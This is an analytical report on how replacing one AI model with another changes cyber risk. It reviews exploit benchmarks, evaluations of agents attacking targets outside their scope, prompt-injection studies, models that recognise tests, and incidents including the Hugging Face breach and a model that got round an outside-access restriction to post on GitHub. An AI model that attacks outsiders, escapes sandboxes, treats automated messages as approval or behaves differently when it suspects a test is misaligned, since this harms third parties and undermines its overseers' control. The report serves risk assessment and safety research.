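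In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues also switched off the target software's standard protections, which make such flaws harder to exploit. They then switched the protections back on and repeated every task that a model had solved.

| Model | Harness | Exploits, protections off | Exploits, protections on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Code | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex CLI | 120 | 21 |
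| GPT-5.4 | Codex CLI | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | Claude Code | 4 | 0 |

Only models with the same harness come close to a controlled swap, and even among those, Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions. The move from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 is better controlled because both used OpenAI's Codex CLI and the same prompt. Successful exploits rose from 54 to 120 with the protections off, and from 3 to 21 with them on. The protections lowered both models' totals but increased the newer model's relative advantage, from about twice as many exploits to seven times as many. A deployer who had seen the protections stop almost all of GPT-5.4's exploits would have overestimated how well they would work against GPT-5.5.

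The drop in success with the protections in place is probably somewhat exaggerated, because Wang and colleagues repeated only tasks that a model had already solved once. A model that solved a task by luck might have failed the second time even without the protections.

Total counts don't show how much the solved tasks differed between models. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved 91 of the same tasks, while Mythos Preview solved another 66 and GPT-5.5 another 29. Replacing Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 would therefore have lowered the total by 37 but added 29 exploits that Mythos Preview had not managed. Each model had only one attempt per task, so some of these differences must be due to chance, as in Li and colleagues' experiments on skills.

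The gap also depends on how success is measured. Agents often gained the forbidden privileges through a different flaw from the one they were asked to use, and the main count excludes these cases. With them included, the two models are nearly level, with Mythos Preview succeeding on 226 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 210. Wang and colleagues have good reason to use the narrower measure, since it lets them compare agents on the same flaw. The owner of a package registry would care more about the wider one, because any flaw that gives the agent control does the same harm.

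### When the newer model does less

Opus 4.7 is newer than Opus 4.6 but produced fewer exploits, 7 compared with 15. Wang and colleagues read its runs and found that it often stopped early after judging that a flaw could not be exploited. Gemini 3.1 Pro often did the same. Opus 4.7 spent an average of 14 minutes on a task, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6.

It matters to a deployer whether Opus 4.7 couldn't write more exploits or stopped trying. If it stopped trying, the elicitation was too weak, and a different instruction or a harness that told it to continue might have produced more exploits. Wang and colleagues did not test this. Their results support the claim that Opus 4.7 did less than Opus 4.6 under these instructions, but not that it is less able. Both counts are also small, and because Wang and colleagues obtained the Opus 4.6 results in collaboration with Anthropic, the two models'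 runs may have differed in other ways.

A short time limit can also hide an increase in ability. When Opus 4.6 had six hours per task instead of two, it made almost all its progress in the first 30 minutes and then stayed at about 15 exploits. Mythos Preview was still adding successes well after two hours. A comparison stopped at 30 minutes would have made the models look more alike than they are. An agent that maintains code overnight may have many hours, so a short test could badly understate the effect of replacing its model.

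Release order is also a poor guide to ability across a provider's product lines. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) studied vulnerabilities that remain open on machines that have not installed the public fix. The researchers work at Anthropic and tested the company's models without safeguards. On 18 fixes for the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced eight working exploits. Opus 4.8, released later, produced two, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 produced one each.

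The models had the same tools, no internet access, and three attempts of up to three million tokens at each stage. The first stage was to make the browser's JavaScript engine crash on the flaw, which shows that the model has found it. The difference was much smaller at this stage, where Mythos Preview succeeded on 14 flaws and Opus 4.8 on 11. The pattern was the same with 21 fixes for the core of Windows. Mythos Preview crashed the system through 18 of the flaws and Opus 4.8 through 15, but Mythos Preview gained full control through eight of them and Opus 4.8 through none. A tester who measured only the first stage would have concluded that the models were nearly interchangeable.

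Counting a flaw as solved after one success in three attempts also hides differences in reliability. Xiao and colleagues gave three of the models 50 attempts each to cause a crash with each of the 18 Firefox flaws. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt for seven flaws, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 did so for one each. This difference may not matter to an attacker with unlimited attempts, but the chance of success on a single attempt matters in a deployment where the opportunity arises only once.

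Xiao and colleagues ran the JavaScript engine without the rest of the browser, and point out that an actual attack would also have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. The eight exploits show that Mythos Preview can do one difficult part of an attack, but they do not measure how many attacks would succeed.

### From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5

The upgrade from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is the clearest case of one that a deployer might actually make. Anthropic (2026) dated the Opus 4.8 system card 28 May and the Opus 5 card 24 July. It presents Opus 5 as better at coding, computer use and long office tasks. It says it did not deliberately train the model on cybersecurity, and attributes the model's offensive skill to its general improvement. The company with the code agent might well have made this swap to get better code, with no obvious reason to expect the following changes, which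 Anthropic measured with safeguards off.

| Test | Size | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147: working exploits | 250 trials | 22 | 131 |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits | 410 trials | 2 | 99 |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with any finding | about 830 targets | 38.5% | 79.4% |
| CyScenarioBench: average solve rate | 9 challenges | 24.4% | 33.7% |

In the Firefox 147 test, the model receives crashes that an earlier model found in that version of the browser and has to build an exploit from them. ExploitBench tests the model on 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, with the software's protections switched on. In OSS-Fuzz, the model has to find a flaw in open-source software without hints and then start to exploit it. CyScenarioBench simulates multi-stage attacks in which the model faces monitoring and simulated employees and has to recover from its mistakes.

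Opus 5 was between less than one and a half times and about fifty times as successful as Opus 4.8, depending on the test. The largest relative gains came where Opus 4.8 had almost never succeeded, so they exaggerate the improvement. The gain on Firefox, from 9% to 52% of trials, was large in both relative and absolute terms. As in Xiao and colleagues' study, the models differed less on partial progress, which Opus 4.8 made in 69% of trials and Opus 5 in 87%.

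Opus 5 may have seen material about the Firefox flaws or their fixes, because Mozilla fixed them in Firefox 148, released in February 2026, and the model's training data runs to May. If Opus 4.8's training data ended earlier, some of the improvement could come from knowledge of these particular flaws rather than greater skill. CyScenarioBench is less open to this problem because its developer, Irregular, wrote the scenarios from scratch and keeps them private. It also showed the smallest gain, but it tests planning over many stages rather than writing exploits, so the smaller gain doesn't show which explanation is right.

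ExploitBench tests whether stopping early lowers a model's score, which the comparison of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did not do. In one of its two conditions, the harness prompts a model to continue if it stops before its budget runs out. With this prompting, Opus 5's average rose only from 9.62 to 10.14 of the test's 16 partial goals, so early stopping had not hidden much of its ability. Opus 4.8 averaged 5.56 with the same prompting.

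Anthropic also ran Opus 5 on a version of ExploitGym with 869 vulnerabilities and reports a substantial improvement over Opus 4.8. The blogger thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 5* that the new model came close to Mythos 5 with two hours per task but fell behind with six. A deployer choosing between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 would need to know how long the agent's sessions last before using either result.

### From a test to one deployment

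These experiments show that ability can increase greatly between adjacent releases while the environment stays fixed. They don't give the probability of the same outcome in a particular company's network. In ordinary use, that probability is a product of three factors, each conditional on the ones before it:

P(outcome) = P(the model attempts it) × P(safeguards let the attempt through) × P(the attempt succeeds)

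The testers tell the model to attack, which brings the first factor close to one, and switch off the provider's filters, which brings the second close to one. They then measure the third factor in a network they designed.

The first factor may be very small in a deployment where nobody asks for an attack. But in AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

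The second factor can remove the whole effect. When Wang and colleagues switched OpenAI's default filters back on, GPT-5.5 went from 120 exploits to none, and in 88.2% of cases the filters stopped it before it had used any tools. Claude Fable 5 shares a system card with the far stronger Mythos 5, but it hands over to Opus 4.8 when its filters detect cybersecurity work. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on such tasks. A company that moved from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 would see little change in this ability as long as the filters recognised the work.

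Openly offensive tasks are easy to recognise, but on path B the code agent reads a log and signs in to a service, which looks much like maintenance. A filter that stops every attempt in ExploitGym might therefore not stop this one. Opus 5's filters permit searching source code for flaws at every access level, because developers need to find bugs in their own programs. Anthropic exempts approved security staff from the filters' blocks on other activities. If the company deploying these agents obtained such an exemption for one of them, that agent could do more with the same model and permissions.

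The third factor could be higher or lower in a real network than in a test. A security team might notice an intrusion that nobody was watching for in Zero Energy. But the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks Zero Energy may be better protected than many real networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling" for the models' capabilities, because larger budgets, better harnesses or human guidance could improve them. The success rate of 12 out of 12 therefore doesn't set an upper or lower limit on the success rate elsewhere.

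Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the result did not prove that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation, but he advised organisations to treat risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. He gave this advice without turning the result into a probability, and the company with the code agent could reason similarly. If its approval assumes that the model can't work out what a logged credential opens, a large gain in a related ability is reason enough to stop relying on that assumption until somebody has tested the new model in the agent's own harness.

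## Experiments on behaviour: what different models attempt or can be led to do

A new model can open an exposure path even if it can do nothing that the old one couldn't. Suppose both models log in successfully half the time when a tester tells them to use the credential in the build log, but in ordinary work the old model tries the credential in one session out of 1,000 and the new one in one out of 20. The probability of path B then rises from 0.05% to 2.5% per session, but a test of ability alone would show no difference between the models.

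Path A can also close if the new model is better at resisting planted instructions. To measure either effect, testers have to stop telling the model to attack. They can leave an opportunity open and see whether the model takes it, or pose as an outsider and try to mislead it.

### The July 2026 runs

In July 2026, AISI accidentally collected evidence of what different models attempt. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its staff ran a security challenge 122 times with seven models, with open internet access and the developers' cyber classifiers switched off. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and found no resulting harm.

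Both of Sol's actions came from a single run. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs, Sol in 1 of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44. If the runs were independent and Mythos 5 and Sol were equally likely to go out of bounds, a gap this large between them would occur by chance only about one time in fifty.

But the runs were not independent. Some agents found and reused accounts and files that earlier agents had left online, and CyberScoop reports that Sol reused another agent's access tokens. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that the challenge had no permitted solution. If Mythos 5 received more of those prompts than Sol did, that alone would make it look worse. The runs show that Mythos 5 sometimes attacks outsiders unasked, but not how much more often it does so than Sol.

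The software developer Simon Willison found the outcome entirely unsurprising, given the open internet access and the disabled classifiers. AISI partly agrees. It had judged open access acceptable with earlier models, then replaced the models in its test environment and kept the old rules on internet access. It concedes that it didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

### A controlled test of the same behaviour

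AISI then built a simulation to measure how often models do this. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, gave each model a hard security exercise and listed the parts of the network it was allowed to attack. Internet access appeared to be on by accident. Each run began with a summary like those a harness writes during a long session. The summary recorded that every earlier attempt had failed, and none of the next steps it listed involved attacking anyone outside the network.

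Another language model, usually Claude Opus 5, simulated the entire environment, writing the response to every command and playing the people whom the tested model contacted. Souly and colleagues ran 100 scenarios five times each, with a limit of 200 turns and OpenAI's cyber classifiers off. They counted the runs in which the model tried to deliver malicious code to an open-source project unrelated to the exercise. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the exact rates as 29.2% for a pre-release version of Astra, 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on fewer scenarios.

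With 500 independent runs per model, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points for Astra and 2 for Sol. Runs of the same scenario tend to have similar results, so the real margins are wider. If all five runs of a scenario always ended the same way, the test would contain only 100 independent observations, and the margins would be about 9 and 5 points. Even then the two ranges would not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

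Souly and colleagues designed the scenarios to bring the behaviour out, so the rates don't predict how often either model would do this in ordinary work. The rates also depend on more than propensity, because many runs ended at an earlier stage when the model couldn't get past a practical obstacle or ran out of turns. Astra is the more able model: it solved the Zero Energy range, where Sol failed. Some of its higher rate may therefore come from overcoming obstacles that stopped Sol.

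Souly and colleagues added the line "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" to the instructions for the ten scenarios that had most often led Astra out of bounds in early testing. Astra's most serious attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. A deployer could easily add such a line, but someone who had only seen GPT-5.5 in these scenarios would have had no reason to think of it.

In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. No human was there to answer, so the harness sent its standard automatic message, an instruction to proceed using best judgement. Astra treated this as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting that the message was probably automatic. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked, so the unchanged message had never worked as an approval before Astra was used. The code agent's harness could easily contain a similar message,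 and people reviewing its access would have no reason to look at it.

### Eight models in the same scenarios

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) later ran the 100 scenarios with eight models, again with classifiers off. They also read the models' written reasoning to find out why those that stopped short of the attack did so.

| Model | Runs | Attempted the full attack | Main stated reason for stopping |
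|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

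Ability and propensity can move in opposite directions, so a deployer can't infer one from the other. Opus 5 was far better than Opus 4.8 at writing exploits, but it attempted the unrequested attack in 1% of runs, compared with 8% for Opus 4.8. The true fall may be larger, because 153 of Opus 4.8's 200 runs filled the model's context before reaching the turn limit, and it might have attacked more often with more room. Both ability and the attack rate rose from Sol to Astra.

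Mythos 5 attempted the attack in 60% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. This was the largest change between a model and its successor, though many deployers would treat an update from 5 to 5.1 as minor.

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but a deployer should not treat the two results as equivalent. When GPT-5.5 held back, it mostly wrote that it saw no practical way to carry out the attack, and Järviniemi and colleagues suspect it would act more often if the attack were easier. Part of its restraint may therefore be a lack of ability or opportunity. These stated reasons are only a rough guide, though, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what determined its behaviour.

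A questionnaire would have made most of the models that Järviniemi and colleagues tested look safer than they were. The researchers rebuilt the most serious July run in simulation, let each model continue the task from just before the attack, and separately asked it whether attacking would harm a real person. Six of the seven models often went ahead in situations where, when asked, they said the attack would harm a real person. The size of this gap between answers and behaviour depended on the wording, and only three models showed a clear gap when the question was just whether the targeted person was real.

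### Ordinary coding tasks

By contrast, OpenAI reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol in its own simulations of more than 54,000 tasks, drawn from its staff's use of its coding agent, Codex. Astra received 34 flags and Sol received 73, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Astra's rate was about one flag per 1,600 tasks.

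Both results can be right, because AISI put the models in a difficult exercise where every permitted route seemed exhausted, while OpenAI used everyday coding work. An agent that maintains code will mostly do everyday work, but it will sometimes get stuck, and the AISI result is more informative about those sessions. OpenAI was also assessing its own product, using scenarios drawn from its own work.

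Socket notes that Astra received fewer flags than Sol overall but more for searching for credentials, the category most relevant to path B. One flagged case involved extracting a service credential and using it to read internal messages. A company that looked only at the total would miss this increase and conclude that replacing Sol with Astra had made path B less likely.

Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of AISI's cybersecurity tests. AISI counts any out-of-scope or prohibited action that serves the task's goal as cheating, so this rate can include much milder acts than attacking an outside project. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues used four earlier models as coding assistants in an AI laboratory, a setting closer to office work, and found no confirmed sabotage of safety research.

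### Resistance to planted instructions

Path A is an *indirect* prompt injection because the agent finds the planted instructions in content it reads. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, distinguishes this from *direct* injection, in which the attacker addresses the agent directly.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 prompt injection attempts against 13 models. About 3% of attempts succeeded, meaning that the agent carried out the harmful action and met the competition's conditions for concealing it. The success rate ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across models and depended more on a model's family and training than on its general capability, so a more capable successor doesn't necessarily make path A less likely. These rates may be higher than a real outsider would achieve,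 because participants could see the agent's whole conversation.

The organisers also took attacks that had worked on one model and tried them on others, which comes closer to a model swap because the attack stays fixed. Attacks that had worked on the most resistant models succeeded against other models 44% to 81% of the time, but attacks that had worked on weak models rarely succeeded against stronger ones. A company that moves to a less resistant model therefore remains exposed to many of the attacks that worked on the old one. If it moves to a more resistant model, most existing attacks on the old one should stop working.

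An outsider can also try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, 100 independent attempts give a 39% chance of at least one success. At 8.5%, ten attempts give a 59% chance. *IterInject* (2026) shows that attackers can do better if they learn from each failure. Its automated attacker revised its planted text after each failed attempt, on the same 248 cases for each of four models.

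| Model | Cases won by the unrevised attack | Cases won in total |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 1 (0.4%) | 86 (35%) |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5 (2%) | 150 (60%) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 5 (2%) | 162 (65%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 8 (3%) | 237 (96%) |

A tester who tried each case once would have found the four models almost equally resistant. When the attacker could revise its attacks, it succeeded in 35% of cases against one model and 96% against another. On all four models, attacks that aimed to steal data needed fewer revisions than attacks that aimed to do direct harm, which makes path A more worrying. The middle column shows first-try successes, calculated as total successes minus those that *IterInject* credits to revision. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, this figure is much too low to fit the reported average of 1.62 tries per success, so the totals are more reliable than the first-try figures. The four models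 come from different developers, so the table compares alternatives that a deployer might choose between, not successive versions of one model.

A low attack rate can also result from how the test was run. In the benchmark *INFUSE* (2026), planted instructions compromised an average of 19.6% of attacked runs across models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only 3.2%, but a cost limit had cut its runs short, so the figure is not evidence of resistance. Rates also depend on the scoring method: the 19.6% average comes from a language model acting as judge, while a simpler automatic check gave 15.4%. A company that scored its old model by one method and its new model by the other could mistake the difference for a change in resistance.

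Replaying recorded sessions holds more of the test fixed, because every model faces the same history. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the security testing company Gray Swan collected 85 sessions from coding and personal agents and replayed each on the model under test, starting at the point where the agent encounters the planted text. The earlier steps in each session came from another model, which can cause odd behaviour. Gray Swan had also trained its automated attacker against Claude models, so a model from another company might look more resistant only because the attacker had not been trained against it. Each attack had to succeed within a single turn, so the test leaves out attacks that need several steps.

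### Models that recognise a test

Tests of a model's propensity to misbehave rely on the model behaving in the test as it would at work. A model that infers that its surroundings are fake may do things that it wouldn't do to real people, in which case the test will overstate its propensity. The test will understate it if the model behaves unusually well, as it may when it infers that somebody is checking its conduct.

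Astra is the main example of the first problem. Järviniemi and colleagues found that it stated in 89% of runs that its tools were returning made-up results, compared with 24% for Sol and under 10% for each of the other models. Attacks may therefore have risen from Sol to Astra partly because Astra is better at spotting a simulation. Souly and colleagues can't say how much of the rise this explains, but they doubt that it explains all of it. Astra sometimes attacked targets that it had earlier described as probably real. It also claimed to find flaws in the simulation that didn't exist, such as a 64-character string having only 63 characters. Astra may have been using the idea of a simulation more to excuse its attacks than as a reason for making them.

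A model can also be wrong about being in a simulation. Anthropic describes four incidents in which test instructions told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite an OpenAI finding that models reasoned about being in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal deployment traffic. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model says that nothing is real. This is sensible for a deployer, because an agent that is careful only with targets it considers real will cause harm when it mistakes a real target for a simulated one.

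The second problem makes the newer Claude models' low rates hard to interpret. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the later Claude models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether the fall from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 came from Anthropic making the model safer or from the new model detecting the test. OpenAI also lists this kind of awareness as a limitation of its alignment results.

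Some arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a model recognises the test in a share r of runs and always behaves well in those. If it attacks in a share q of the runs it doesn't recognise, the measured rate m is

m = (1 − r) × q

so q = m / (1 − r). With a measured rate of 1% and recognition in 90% of runs, the model would attack in 10% of the situations that it took to be real. A measured rate of zero needs similar care. If a model completes 300 runs without attacking but recognises the test in 270 of them, only 30 runs are informative, and 30 clean runs are compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%. If it recognises none of them, the upper limit is about 1%.

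The two problems also distort comparisons between developers. Recognition may have raised Astra's rate to 32% and lowered Opus 5.5's to 0%, so the real difference between these models could be smaller than the measured one.

### Results with the filters off

AISI switched off the developers' cyber classifiers in all three sets of runs. Souly and colleagues think OpenAI's classifiers would probably have blocked much of what Astra did, and OpenAI stresses that its models had reduced safeguards in the July tests, unlike in ordinary deployment. The 29.2% therefore measures how often the model tries when no filter stops it, and a deployer with filters can't use it to estimate harm.

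Turning the filters on may even reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose, using invented figures, that the filters stop 99% of Astra's attempts and 90% of Sol's. Astra would then succeed in at most 0.3% of runs and Sol in at most 0.6%, although Astra tries more than four times as often. Providers often change their filters along with the model, so a deployer has no reason to assume that the filters stop the same share of attempts before and after a swap.

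A test without filters also can't show whether a model stops or looks for another route when a filter blocks it. The attack rates in *INFUSE* have a similar limitation, since they come from agents without defences. If the code agent's harness screens bug reports for planted instructions, its owner needs to know how often the new model follows the instructions that get through.

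## Case reports: incidents and the part the model played

Several conditions have often changed together before an incident. To judge how much a new model contributed, an investigator has to ask whether the model changed, whether its permissions, network rules or safeguards changed, and which difference explains the outcome.

### The same flaw with Opus 4.8 and Opus 5

In July 2026, researchers at the security company Hacktron took part in OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report weaknesses in the company's systems. According to Punto Informatico's *Ricercatori hanno usato Claude per colpire OpenAI*, they used Claude Opus 4.8 to find a flaw in the software behind OpenAI's discussion forum, but could not turn it into a working exploit. TechRadar's *White hat hackers just breached OpenAI using Anthropic's Claude* reports that Opus 4.8 struggled over several sessions, and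 that Anthropic released Opus 5 the same day. Within hours, an agent running on Opus 5 produced a working exploit against a local copy of the forum software.

The researchers used the result to take over an OpenAI employee's ChatGPT account, which was connected to the company's private code. TechRadar describes this as full access to the code, but Punto Informatico reports that the researchers went no further than the accounts. OpenAI fixed the problem within 14 hours and paid the researchers $6,500.

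Neither outlet mentions a change to the forum between the failed sessions and the successful one, so an access review would probably have given the same result on both days. The case is consistent with Anthropic's own tests of the two models. It is close to a before-and-after comparison, but Opus 5 had a head start because Opus 4.8 had already found the flaw and the researchers had seen which approaches failed. They also ran Opus 5 in a loop that kept trying, and may not have done the same with Opus 4.8.

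The safeguards may have differed too. TechRadar cites a Wall Street Journal report that the researchers used a special version of Claude, which Anthropic offers to qualified security staff. If they had earlier used Opus 4.8 with its ordinary filters, some of the improvement came from the change in access. The improvement could also have been partly due to chance. A model with a 20% chance of success per session will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so a later success would not require a better model.

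A fairer comparison would give each model the same notes and the same number of hours. Hacktron describes a similar test of other models in *Security research & insights*. The company gave five models the same working exploit and a new target. Two frontier models succeeded and three open models failed. Hacktron also reports that open-weights models are quickly catching up at finding flaws. Models may therefore differ less at finding flaws than at exploiting them, which would fit Opus 4.8's partial success and the experiments by Xiao and colleagues.

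People steered the work throughout. The researchers estimate that the attack took a few days of the agent's time and a few hours of their own. Over two months, they used the same flaw against several other companies, spending less than $3,000 on model use. They know of only one company, Shopify, that noticed. AISI's simulated networks had no security team to respond, and this experience suggests that having one does not always help.

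OpenAI had not deployed Opus 5 in its forum. The researchers used the model from outside and told it to attack, so the case provides no evidence of what Opus 5 would do unasked as a code agent. It is more relevant to path C, in which someone exploits a flaw in the package registry. A new model may be able to exploit a flaw that an earlier one failed to exploit, and outsiders can use the new model even if the company keeps the old one in its own agent.

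### OpenAI's paused long-horizon model

The case of OpenAI's model for long tasks is closer to a model swap, because OpenAI staff used the model on the company's own systems. OpenAI had designed it to work alone for very long periods and had announced that it disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in mathematics. During limited, monitored internal use, the model then took several actions that nobody had approved.

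In one case, the model's instructions were to post results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service. The public benchmark it was working on asked participants to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour getting past the restriction on outside access and then published its work on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six successive record-setting entries cite it. If the code agent posted private text on a public tracker, its owner would have the same difficulty retracting it.

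OpenAI gives several reasons why its earlier tests had not shown this behaviour. It had designed them for models that work for shorter periods, and some unwanted actions appear only after a model has persisted for a long time. In the GitHub case, a half-hour test would have shown the model failing to get out, much like its predecessors. OpenAI's controls also assessed actions one at a time, although a series of acceptable steps could have an unacceptable result. Its models were also worse at retaining their instructions in long runs.

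OpenAI concludes that tests should match the length and variety of real sessions, and that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything. It therefore recommends starting with limited, monitored use. The advice is sensible, but the GitHub submission became public even though OpenAI had limited the deployment. Deployers therefore also have to limit what the model can reach during the trial.

The model probably accounts for most of the difference, because earlier models had stopped at the same kind of restriction. But the new model also worked for longer, so it met more obstacles and had more attempts at each. OpenAI does not report how an earlier model would have behaved if a harness had kept it working as long.

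OpenAI paused access and, before restoring it, built tests from the incidents, trained the model to keep to its instructions over long runs, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. Staff then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged every case they missed to be low severity. In one of those cases, the model explored other machines belonging to its user and tried and failed to enter machines belonging to other employees. A company that kept sensitive credentials on such machines might consider that case more severe.

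OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access. It had changed both the model and the monitoring, so it's impossible to tell from this record which change helped. The record also covers only this deployment. OpenAI published it on 20 July, the same day its investigators linked agents in a separate set of tests to a break-in at another company.

### The Hugging Face breach

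In July 2026, OpenAI agents that the company had meant to isolate during cybersecurity tests reached the internet and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the breach mainly to an unreleased research model running with reduced safeguards.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack with a researcher from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part, roughly 95% of them running on the research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. These shares don't show how much more likely the research model was to attack, because that also depends on how many agents OpenAI had started on each model. If 95% of all the agents in the tests had run on the research model,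 the two models would have joined at the same rate.

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes the research model as comparable in scale to Sol, but trained for persistence and for collaboration between agents. A deployer who compared the two models only by size would have missed the important difference in their training.

The timing also suggests that a new model was involved. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI began testing the research model on 7 May. On 8 May, according to OpenAI, an agent in a training run tried and failed to gain internet access it was not supposed to have. By 26 May, agents had succeeded. But OpenAI trained several new models during May and June, so the 8 May attempt may have come from a different one.

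In early July, OpenAI tightened the boundary without replacing the model. After an outage, it took the affected software offline, revoked credentials and blocked the weaknesses it knew about. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were online again the next day because they had found other flaws that OpenAI did not know about. The breach required these unknown flaws, but such flaws often exist for years before anyone finds them, so their existence doesn't explain why the breach happened that summer.

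The agents ran without the filters, standing instructions and reviewing model that OpenAI uses in its products, which probably made a large difference. After the breach, the company built a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the production harness and instructions, which is comparable to the fall from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 in AISI's simulations.

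OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and they may not have used the model that led the attack. According to METR, OpenAI had deactivated the research model and said its own researchers could not use it either. It is therefore uncertain whether the safeguards would have restrained that model as strongly.

OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But it improved this monitoring with knowledge of the incident, so the claim is partly hindsight. An alert also might not have been enough, because when a security tool flagged unusual activity on 27 June and staff traced it to agents in one of these tests, the on-call team advised that the test didn't need to stop. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) emphasises that OpenAI did not learn of the breach until a week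 after it happened.

The tasks pushed the agents towards cheating. The test was ExploitGym, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on an improvised message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board when they were allowed more reasoning, and OpenAI allowed some of them far more than its products do. The code agent could face similar pressure if its owner told it to fix an unfixable build and let it work all night.

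The 700 agents did not decide independently. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack and found that over 90% quickly joined in. One agent's discovery made the others more likely to succeed. For example, one Sol agent repeated an attack that other agents had developed, so Sol's part in the breach does not show what Sol would have done alone. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model used material that earlier agents had left behind. A deployer who replaces a model could have the same problem, because the old model may leave notes or credentials that make the new model's task easier.

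Flaws in the training environment may have helped produce the behaviour the model later used to exploit other flaws. According to OpenAI, the research model was trained while agents already had an unintended way to communicate and reach the internet. Its unauthorised probing of its surroundings increased during one of its training runs, and the training process sometimes rewarded that probing.

When an incident depends on both a new model and missing safeguards, the blame can't be divided into percentages. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a breach is 0.1% with the older model and full safeguards, 1% if either the model is replaced or the safeguards are removed, and 10% if both happen. Each change by itself accounts for only 0.9 of the total rise of 9.9 percentage points. The other 8.1 points appear only when both changes are made, and no calculation can determine which change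 they belong to.

Two narrower questions are easier to answer: why the breach happened when it did, and what could have prevented it. If OpenAI usually ran such tests with reduced safeguards, the new model is the most likely reason for the timing, perhaps together with the large reasoning budgets. The production safeguards could well have prevented the breach, and so could a sandbox without the flaws. METR did not examine the safeguards or the model's training, so the evidence on both comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in showing that its commercial products are safer than its research models.

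### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

The Hugging Face breach led other developers to review their own tests. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its review had found that three Claude models broke into real organisations during evaluations run by outside groups, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly slows research after its own models secretly coordinated hacks*. The stated cause was the configuration error mentioned earlier, which left a supposedly offline simulation connected to the internet.

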